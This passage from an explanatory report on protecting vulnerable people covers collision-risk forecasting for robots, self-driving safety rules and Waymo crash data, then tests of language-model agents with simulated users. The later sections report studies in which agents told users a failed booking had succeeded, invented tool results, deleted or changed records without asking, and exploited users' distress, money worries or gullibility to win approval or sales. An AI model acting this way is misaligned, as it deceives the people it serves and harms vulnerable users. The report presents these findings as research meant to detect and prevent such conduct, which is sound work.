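Fisac and colleagues' robot rejects any position where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. In this example, it could pass close beside the person after the three steps towards the sink, but would have to keep away after the first sidestep. It doesn't need to know whether the person is avoiding a spill, looking for something or drunk.

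The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. They compared their adaptive robot with two whose β was fixed, one at high confidence in the model and the other at low confidence. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance and also finished sooner than the others. When people walked to an unknown goal, it kept about the same distance from them as the others did but finished several seconds sooner.

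These were recordings, so nobody could react to the drone. The robot also applies the 1% limit to each moment separately, so ten independent moments with a 1% risk each would carry a total risk of nearly 10%. Fisac and colleagues argue that replanning makes up for this, since the robot can change course as the estimated risk rises.

The more serious gap is that a low β spreads the forecast only over movements already in the model. In this experiment, people either stood still or walked at about 1 m/s. A running child would have been outside every forecast, even at β = 0. The forecast also widens only after a person first moves unexpectedly, which may be too late if that movement is a fall into the robot's path.

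Lu, Bui and colleagues made the method fast enough for a real robot among up to five people (*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, 2026). Their program simulates 8,192 possible futures for a person at once, and can update its forecast about 125 times a second when there is only one person to track. The robot drove at up to 1.1 m/s in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room.

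At first the forecasts filled most of the free floor and made the robot too cautious, which is the freezing problem again. Lu and colleagues then programmed the robot on the assumption that people standing still won't suddenly move fast. This freed up space, but a child standing at a kerb may do exactly that. Their planner also penalised a route only when the chance of a collision reached 10%, ten times Fisac and colleagues' limit. Lu and colleagues saw some near misses, which they blame on tracking errors and differences between the model and real behaviour. They recommend adding reachability analysis.

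### Narrowing the worst case by type

Hu's safety filter combines reachability with learning about the person. In a simulated road scene, the person ahead of the car could be on foot, moving at up to 2 m/s, or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter, moving at up to 8 m/s. The person could also be heading for any of nine places. The car updates the probability of each type as it observes the person, and prepares for the worst movement by any type that is still likely enough. The cut-off for pedestrian versus Segway is a probability of 20%.

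In 1,000 trials, the simulated person tried to cause a collision and also moved ambiguously to keep the car unsure of their type.

| Safety filter | Trials without a collision or leaving the road | Trials in which the car finished its task in time |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only positions and speeds | 77.7% | 37.6% |
| Also considers what the car will learn | 94.3% | 99.8% |

The first filter was meant to cover every movement, but both filters are neural networks that only approximate the calculation. As a result, the first filter, though more cautious, was both less safe and slower than the second.

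The second filter depends heavily on recognising the person correctly. In 475 of a further 20,000 trials, the person moved outside the limits that the car had inferred for them, and 338 of those trials ended unsafely, compared with about one in 200 of the others. The cut-off can also exclude rare types just when they matter. In the soup example, weak grip had a probability of 19% after the first hesitation, so a 20% cut-off would have excluded it.

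Hu addresses this by training a second program to recognise starting situations in which the car is likely to misjudge the person, and not using the filter in those situations. This excluded about 5% of situations and raised the certified level of safety from 97.3% to 99.2%. The 99.2% figure applies only to the simulated opponent used in the tests. The car still needs a way to act in the excluded situations, and Hu suggests a more cautious backup filter or, in assisted driving, returning control to the driver, which would be a poor choice if the driver is drunk or asleep.

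### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Self-driving cars can't allow for every possible movement either, since any oncoming car could swerve into them. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that allows only for what other drivers could reasonably do. Its best-known rule gives the safe distance behind another car:

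gap = v<sub>r</sub>t + at² ÷ 2 + (v<sub>r</sub> + at)² ÷ 2b<sub>r</sub> − v<sub>f</sub>² ÷ 2b<sub>f</sub>

v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes that the rear car might still be accelerating at a during that time, and then brakes at b<sub>r</sub> or harder. b<sub>f</sub> is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

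Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes up to 1 second to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It could travel 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres before it stops. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it travels 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 56.5 metres.

| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Safe gap |
|---|---|
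| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| It hits something and stops dead | 81.5 m |

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that cars which follow the rule never collide along their direction of travel. Hasuo (2022) stresses in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that such a theorem guarantees safety only when its assumptions hold.

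Suppose a self-driving car keeps the 48.2-metre gap behind a drunk driver, who sees a parked van late and brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6. In the formula's worst case, the self-driving car accelerates during its response time and hits the other car at about 8 m/s (29 km/h). If it didn't accelerate, it would stop about 3 metres short. Because the rule assumes that the self-driving car may accelerate, the gap can make up for some of another driver's error, but a designer can't rely on that. If the drunk driver hits the van, even the 56.5-metre gap may be too short.

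The rule offers still less protection from a distracted driver behind, because the self-driving car can't make that driver keep a safe distance. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as rules that would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them. But a self-driving car can follow every rule and still crash if another driver is drunk or distracted. Although the rules then help to show who was responsible, they do little for an injured passenger.

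A cautious car may also change how others drive. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022) models drivers who learn that self-driving cars always give way and start to push in. In a simulation of one kind of encounter, this raised the risk of a crash from 0.078% to 0.109%. But the risk fell in two of the four kinds considered. On a narrow road with hazards such as falling rocks, pushing in settled more quickly who would go first. When cars change lanes at high speed, slowing down to give way can itself make a crash more likely. The drivers were mathematical models, assumed to ignore the small risk of a crash.

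### What the crash records show

Crash data can show both how many crashes driverless cars avoid and how many of the remaining crashes are someone else's fault. A car that brakes erratically might be blamed for few crashes even though it causes many drivers to run into the back of it. Counting every crash the car is involved in, whoever is at fault, includes these collisions.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same places and years. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. It uses the reports that US law requires after crashes involving automated cars, but counts only the crashes that the researchers judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management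 (2026), an insurance trade publication, Waymo's taxis had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate.

The table adds two figures, for injury crashes and single-vehicle crashes, from Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

| Kind of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% lower |
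| Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
| Crashes with no other vehicle | 85% lower |
| The car runs into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle runs into the back of the car | 40% lower |

Waymo's cars therefore avoid most of the rear-end crashes in which they would hit another vehicle, and a smaller share of those in which another vehicle would hit them. The last row is the closest measure in these data of how well the cars cope with other drivers' failures. Teoh and colleagues also found that automated cars were seldom the main contributor to a crash, but that doesn't show how many crashes the cars avoided.

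The results varied by city. Axios reports 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and a slightly higher crash rate in Austin, where the sample was small. The results also don't apply to other companies' cars.

Waymo's own figures cover more miles and more kinds of road user. Waymo says its study of 56.7 million miles, which the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. In a September 2026 update covering about 270 million miles, Waymo (2026) reports reductions of 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. Its June 2026 analysis found 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Both that analysis and the accepted study count crashes regardless of fault.

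### Children, disabled people and drunk road users

None of these figures gives separate results for children, older people, disabled people or people who have been drinking, and a low overall rate doesn't show that the rate is low for each group. If blind pedestrians, say, made up 7% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure, a driverless car could prevent none of those injuries and still show a 93% reduction if it prevented all the others.

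Impairment among human drivers also affects the comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey, who points out that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy". Some of the benefit presumably comes from replacing those drivers with a machine that doesn't drink or get tired. That protects everyone nearby, including vulnerable people, but it doesn't show that the machine can predict a drunk pedestrian's movements.

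Until there is better evidence, designers have to reason from how people differ. A child may move faster than forecast, and someone with a walking frame may move more slowly. At a typical 1.4 m/s, a pedestrian crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds. At 0.5 m/s, crossing takes 7 seconds, and a car timed to pass behind them would arrive while they were still in the lane. The safety layer should therefore allow for any speed from standing still to a child's sprint. Where a car can't allow for both extremes at its current speed, as on a narrow street beside a school, it has to slow down before anyone steps out.

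Watching for unusual movement will protect some of these people better than others. If a drunk pedestrian sways, the car's confidence in its forecast will drop quickly and it will leave more room. A blind pedestrian may walk in a straight line, so the forecast will be accurate and confidence will stay high, but the car will be wrong if it also expects them to notice it and step back. The norms from the crossing study, in which the vehicle tends to go first, are unsafe with this person for the same reason.

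If crash reports recorded people's ages, any disability that affected how they moved or what they noticed, and whether they had been drinking, the reports could show whether such precautions work. Some of these groups are small, so even hundreds of millions of miles of driving may include only a few crashes involving them. Tests on a closed track, with dummies that run, stop halfway or fall, could find some failures sooner and without endangering anyone.

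## How well do language-model agents serve confused, impatient or vulnerable users?

Language-model agents book flights, refund orders and write code for the public. An agent that misjudges a user can make a wrong booking or give harmful advice, whereas a robot that does so can cause a collision. The agent also has less information about the user than a robot that can watch a person move. A customer who types a short, vague answer may be busy, confused, wary of sharing personal details or writing in a second language.

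### Simulated customers

Testing an agent with thousands of real customers is slow and expensive, so researchers usually have another language model play the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, this user simulator receives a written goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes, and chats with the agent. The agent can look up and change an airline's or shop's records but must follow the company's policies. A program then checks whether the final records match the correct ones.

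*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer on 165 of these tasks. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

The simulators made the agent's job easier. People sent short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for the GPT-4o simulator. The simulator was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. A person might open with a first name and a question about a return, whereas a simulator would give a full name, an email address and an order number at once. When things went wrong, people complained more, while simulators tended to try another approach politely.

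*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) points out that default user simulators are alike because they take on the habits of the models behind them. A more capable model doesn't reliably simulate a more realistic customer. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, people scored 92.7 on a 100-point index of similarity to real users when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to behave more like a person, some habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

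The automatic check is a poor guide to whether customers were satisfied. When it marked a conversation as a failure, people considered the conversation successful 71% of the time. When it marked one as a success, they considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of the time. Some of these people may have been wrong, since customers can't see the company's records and may believe they received a refund when they didn't.

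Simulators also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulators were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer.

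### Which behaviours do most damage?

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built simulated users who are difficult to deal with but eventually give the agent everything it needs. They tested five models on τ-bench and MultiWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings. The table shows how far success fell relative to a cooperative user, averaged across all five models and both tests. A fall from 50% to 40% counts as 20%.

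| Behaviour | Example | Average fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic talk | Asks for sightseeing tips while booking a train, and complains if the agent ignores the question | 29% |
| Incomplete messages | Writes "Book train, 2", or sends a message cut off halfway | 18% |
| Requests for unavailable services | Wants a window seat when the system can't reserve one | 12% |
| Impatience | Insults or threatens the agent after a delay or failure | 11% |

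Friendly chat therefore hurt the agents' performance more than abuse did. Agents that tried to deal with the chat often never made the booking, partly because each conversation was limited to 30 steps. With impatient users, agents used up steps apologizing. When users asked for unavailable services, some agents repeatedly fetched the same instructions, while Qwen3-235B more often invented the results of lookups it had never run.

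Agents did worse when users combined difficult behaviours. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate on MultiWOZ was 92.7% with cooperative users and stayed above 88% with each difficult behaviour alone. It fell to 76.1% when users both wandered off topic and sent incomplete messages, as someone who is lonely and confused might.

Training on difficult users helped the agent serve them without making it worse for cooperative ones. When Shim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only on conversations with cooperative users, it succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users but 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. After training that included all four difficult behaviours, these rates were 93.5% and 85.7%.

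The researchers then gave extra weight to incomplete messages, which the agent still handled worst. Its success rate with users who sent them rose from 78.4% to 82.3%, while the average over all five kinds of user fell by only 0.3 points, from 86.9% to 86.6%.

### Do agents fail safely?

An unfinished booking is annoying, but the customer can usually try again. A wrong action may be impossible to undo. To see how often agents act when they should ask, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, took tasks that models could already solve and introduced one of four faults into the instructions:

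- The user's goal is unclear.
- The request rests on a false assumption.
- A necessary detail is missing or buried in distracting ones.
- The wording is ambiguous.

Seven models attempted tasks on computer systems and databases, and tasks that used online services. When the models couldn't ask questions, faulty requests reduced success on the system and database tasks by 41% to 50% on average, depending on the fault, and missing details caused the largest drop. On the online-service tasks, the average drop ranged from 13% to 34%, and false assumptions caused the largest.

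Agents often took unsafe actions even when they could ask the user for clarification. On the system and database tasks, they used a high-risk tool without first clarifying the request in over 70% of cases where it contained a false assumption or lacked a detail, and in about 40% of cases where the user's goal was unclear. These were test environments, but a similar mistake in a company's database could destroy a customer's records.

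Asking questions raised success on these tasks, by 11 to 24 points when a detail was missing. But it lowered success with online services, by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. After switching to asking questions, some agents wrote commands in a format the service couldn't read. Others gave up after an ordinary technical error they could have worked around. A designer who tells an agent to ask more questions therefore also has to test whether it can return to the task afterwards.

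The simulated users had five styles of making decisions. Agents succeeded with 70% of spontaneous users, who decide quickly, but with only 57% of avoidant users, who hold back details and put off choices. Two of the seven models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, did worst with dependent users, who lack confidence and rely on the agent's suggestions. They may accept the agent's wrong guess when a more confident person would correct it.

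*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when they need to ask a cooperative user. The benchmark has 516 tasks in nine simulated apps, including ones for shopping, email and payments. Some tasks have an ambiguous instruction, such as "return the shirt" when the user has bought two. Others are impossible, or need the user's approval before the agent goes ahead, for example because a price has risen. The simulated user answers from a fixed list of questions and answers, and declines to help with anything else.

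The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 48.6% of the tasks, and in 35.7% of those that combined two or three of these problems. Much of the difficulty lay in talking to the user. An agent using GPT-5.5 succeeded in 41.8% of the tasks, but in 78.1% when the researchers gave it all of the user's answers in advance, and in 12.8% when the user refused to reveal anything. The 41.8% was scored slightly more strictly, because the agent also had to ask every necessary question.

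In failed tasks, agents asked fewer than half of the necessary questions. Some didn't detect that information was missing, and others detected the gap but made up the answer. The score counts a wrong purchase and an unfinished one equally, so it doesn't show how many failures would have harmed someone.

Developers have since released stronger models than those in these three tests, so current agents may do better. But the simulated users always knew what they wanted, which made the tests easier. A person with a failing memory might give a wrong answer even to a well-chosen question.

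### Persona Policies

Shim and colleagues chose their difficult behaviours by hand. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* introduces Persona Policies, a method that searches for realistic behaviours automatically. A persona policy is a short text, added to the simulator's instructions, that changes how the user communicates without changing what the user wants. The method evolves a program that writes these texts:

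1. The program writes several personas for each task. It starts with four traits: brevity, scepticism, frustration and vagueness.
2. A simulator plays each persona in a conversation with an agent.
3. Software scores the conversations for human-likeness and coverage.
4. A language model reads the scores and some of the best and worst conversations, then edits the program.
5. The process repeats, keeping a varied collection of the best programs.

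To measure human-likeness, the researchers describe the user's side of each conversation with 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the user pushes back. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations then estimates the probability that the user is human.

Coverage measures whether the personas are as varied as real people. The software treats each conversation's 19 numbers as a point in space and calculates

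coverage = 1 − (D<sub>1</sub> + D<sub>2</sub>) ÷ 2d

D<sub>1</sub> is the average distance from a real conversation to the nearest simulated one, and D<sub>2</sub> is the average distance from a simulated conversation to the nearest real one. The average distance between two real conversations is d. Any negative result counts as 0. If the personas are all alike, many real people are far from any of them, which raises D<sub>1</sub>. Bizarre personas raise D<sub>2</sub>.

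| Simulated shop customers | Human-likeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Program before evolution | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Program after evolution | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Real people | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The evolved programs contained practical instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. Their personas included a distracted commuter and a forgetful elderly person. When the researchers started from polite, patient and trusting traits instead, evolution produced a similar range of behaviour, so the difficult behaviour didn't depend on the starting traits.

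Sixteen people then read 87 conversations without knowing who had played the customer. They judged the evolved personas to be human 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% and the default simulator 46.5%. A persona can pass as human in a chat about a refund without representing any particular group, and the experiment didn't check whether the forgetful persona behaves like people with memory problems.

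The researchers also trained an agent, based on the model Gemma 4 31B, on conversations with these personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, it completed 36.4% of its tasks, compared with 29.5% for an agent built from the same model and trained on the same amount of data, but only on conversations with the default simulator. The reported 23% gain is relative, and the absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points. The comparison isolates the benefit of training with more varied conversation partners, but doesn't show how much either agent improved on the untrained model.

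The share of chats with unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%, which may matter more to users than the rise in success. Both results are uncertain. If each agent had about half of the chats, the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points for the change in success and 9 for the change in unwanted actions. When the researchers compared the agents task by task, they found a larger advantage, about double the odds of success.

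Coverage is also an average over real conversations, so rare kinds of user barely affect it. The customer-service personas drew on 495 conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which crowd workers played a role. If two of those conversations came from people with a certain impairment, a program that ignored both would lose almost no coverage. As with population training in games, a designer who wants to protect rare users has to add them deliberately.

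### Training that singles out vulnerable users

An agent that learns to recognise rare users may not treat them better. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that simulated users gave their replies. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly.

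In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. Most users gave a thumbs up to sound advice. The other 2% were "gameable", meaning they gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior. Each conversation included background that hinted at the user's character. After training, the chatbot encouraged many of the gameable users to go ahead and treated the other users appropriately. It still learned to target gameable users when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

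The arithmetic of average approval explains why even 2% was enough:

average approval = 0.98 × approval from most users + 0.02 × approval from gameable users

A model that can tell the two groups apart can raise the second term without lowering the first. When the soup robot can't identify people with a weak grip, it hands over the soup too quickly for them, because a fast handover suits everyone else. The chatbot harmed a rare group because it could identify them and was maximising their approval instead of their welfare.

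In another setting, the model had to book tickets, but its booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error, and they gave poor ratings when the model reported it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

Standard remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying but learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. In the therapy setting, mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which contained few of the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

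All of the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies. They did not test real people, which would have been costly and possibly unethical. The experiment therefore shows what behavior this kind of training can produce, but not how often that behavior occurs in commercial products.

### Hidden sales goals

A business's instructions can lead a model to exploit someone, even if the model had no harmful training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They asked each model many times which of two options it would recommend, then gave it a hidden instruction to sell the other.

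Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence. In one pair, the customer was either very short of money or had no money worries. The researchers counted how often the model used this sentence as a reason to buy, then calculated

targeting = (rise in exploitation with a vulnerable customer) − (rise in exploitation with the matched customer)

Each rise is the rate with the hidden goal minus the rate without it. Subtracting the second rise removes any increase in pressure that applies to everyone.

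Fourteen of the models pursued the sales goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money worries to do so. Across the nine open models, targeting was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money worries. These figures rose to 11.6 and 15.8 when the instruction promised points for each sale. One model that had always recommended a $420 refund told a customer who was short of money to take a $150 voucher, and gave the lack of money as the reason.

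The models didn't exploit every weakness. Targeting was slightly negative for customers who said they didn't understand the subject, and about zero for those with nobody to ask. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never pursued the hidden goal. GPT-5.4 mini pursued it in 31% of replies but used money worries less often than the matched statement. It advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Developers can therefore build models that recognise financial strain without exploiting it.

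Detecting exploitation from outside is harder. Trained detectors were right 79% of the time when given only the reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message. Language models without this training were right at most 62% of the time. Among the open models' exploitative replies, the detector missed 15% to 29% of those to vulnerable customers and 8% to 16% of those to other customers. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because comforting and exploitative replies use many of the same words.

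The detector also did worse with vulnerabilities that its training had left out. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 73, compared with 84 for a detector trained on the same amount of data that covered every vulnerability. A detector trained on distress and debt may therefore not protect someone with dementia.

These were single replies to invented customers, so they don't show whether people would have followed the advice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment with real people in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold. They still rated the advisers as helpful, so satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the problem.

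### Delusions, dementia, low literacy and drink

Much of the public concern about vulnerable users comes from court cases. On 14 October 2026, eight American states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa's lawsuit alleges ChatGPT encourages paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states also argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforces their delusions.

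These are allegations, and they don't establish how often such conversations happen. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. It also wants rules that cover the whole industry. The company says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but a few could still be using it for hours, and they may be the ones most at risk.

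None of the experiments above set out to recruit people who had delusions or dementia, read with difficulty, or had been drinking, so they give only rough hints about how agents would serve these people. Someone with low literacy may send brief, incomplete messages, which lowered success in Shim and colleagues' tests. But the simulated users in those tests can read long, complicated replies without trouble, so the tests wouldn't show whether such a person understood the agent.

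Asking users to confirm an action is weak protection when their judgement is impaired. Letting a drunk user cancel the next day would be safer. For a user with dementia, it might help if the agent messaged a relative they had chosen in advance.

### Infer vulnerability or protect everyone equally?

An agent can protect vulnerable users by inferring from the conversation who they are and treating them differently, or by giving everyone the same protections. Inference can prevent harm that fixed rules would miss. For example, a question about how long a person can go without sleep is usually harmless, but an agent should treat it as a warning sign if the user has just described three nights awake and a secret mission.

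Inferring who is vulnerable also leads to many mistakes when vulnerability is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of users are vulnerable, and a detector recognises 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would find 1,600 vulnerable people, miss 400 and wrongly flag 4,900 others. If the agent refused to help everyone flagged, about three-quarters of those refusals would be mistakes. The mistakes would matter much less if the agent only checked how the person was doing.

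Apart from the stigma of a wrong label, an agent's knowledge about a user can also be misused. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours models that learn about individual users, but warns that a model could use someone's emotional vulnerabilities to manipulate them. Williams and colleagues' chatbot did so because it earned approval that way, and 12 of Jiang and colleagues' models did so to make a sale.

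Users can't be expected to protect themselves from manipulation by AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little evidence that teaching people about AI reduces manipulation, and notes that people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived. It adds that training models not to manipulate has had mixed success.

The case for equal protection is strongest where it barely inconveniences typical users. An agent should never say a booking succeeded without having checked, use anyone's distress to sell them something, or delete records on a guess. These rules delay a typical customer by a few seconds at most. They also protect the 400 people the detector in the example missed, including those who hide their condition or don't know they have one.

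Inferring that a user is confused or vulnerable is useful for protections that would be a burden if they applied to everyone, such as a slower pace, simpler wording or a suggestion to talk to a doctor. The inference should only add protection, and an agent with a sales target shouldn't use it to decide what to sell. A company can test whether its agent misuses the inference with paired messages like those of Jiang and colleagues. The agent isn't ready for the public if customers who mention debt or distress get advice that is worse for them than what other customers get.
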